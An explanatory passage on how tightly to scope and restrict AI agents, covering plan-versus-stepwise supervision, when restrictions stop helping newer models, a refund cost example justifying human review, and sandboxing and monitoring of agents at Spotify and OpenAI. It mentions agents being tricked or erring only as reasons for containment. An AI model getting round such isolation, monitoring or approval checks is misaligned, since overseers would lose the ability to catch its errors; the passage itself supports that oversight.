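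Even on predictable work, closely supervising each step may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues cite a study of agents that call tools to work with data. Agents that made a complete plan and changed it only when needed were as accurate as agents that reconsidered after every step, while using a third to a half as many tokens.

As models improve, some kinds of scoping become less useful. A fixed sequence of steps helped GPT-4o, and a hand-built contest strategy helped o1, but better models did well without either. Other kinds seem to stay useful for longer. A precise request still specifies the task, and dividing a very large project into parts with their own checks still helped the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Each time a new model comes out, a developer can find out whether a restriction is still worthwhile by removing it and rerunning the same tasks several times.

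That test isn't enough for restrictions that exist to limit damage. An agent that can't send money won't necessarily make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes will cost less. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and each wrong payment costs $500. If it makes the payments itself and gets 1% wrong, the mistakes cost $5,000. If it can only prepare refunds, and a person reviews each one for $2 and catches every mistake, the total cost is $2,000, even if the agent gets 10% wrong. Letting the agent pay directly would save money only if its error rate fell below 0.4%.

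Spotify restricts its agent partly to make it predictable, and counts security as a further benefit. The agent runs in an isolated container with few programs and almost no access to other systems. A better model might work well without such a limited set of tools, but the isolation would still limit the harm if the model made a mistake or someone tricked it.

An agent can therefore have a broad task and still have little power to do damage. OpenAI let its agents attempt the Navier–Stokes problem using any approach, but it isolated and monitored them and gave them only a stored copy of the internet to read. The jeweller could similarly let an agent propose any marketing idea but require approval before it sends anything. This would give the jeweller a chance to stop bad ideas, though it wouldn't make the agent's ideas any better.
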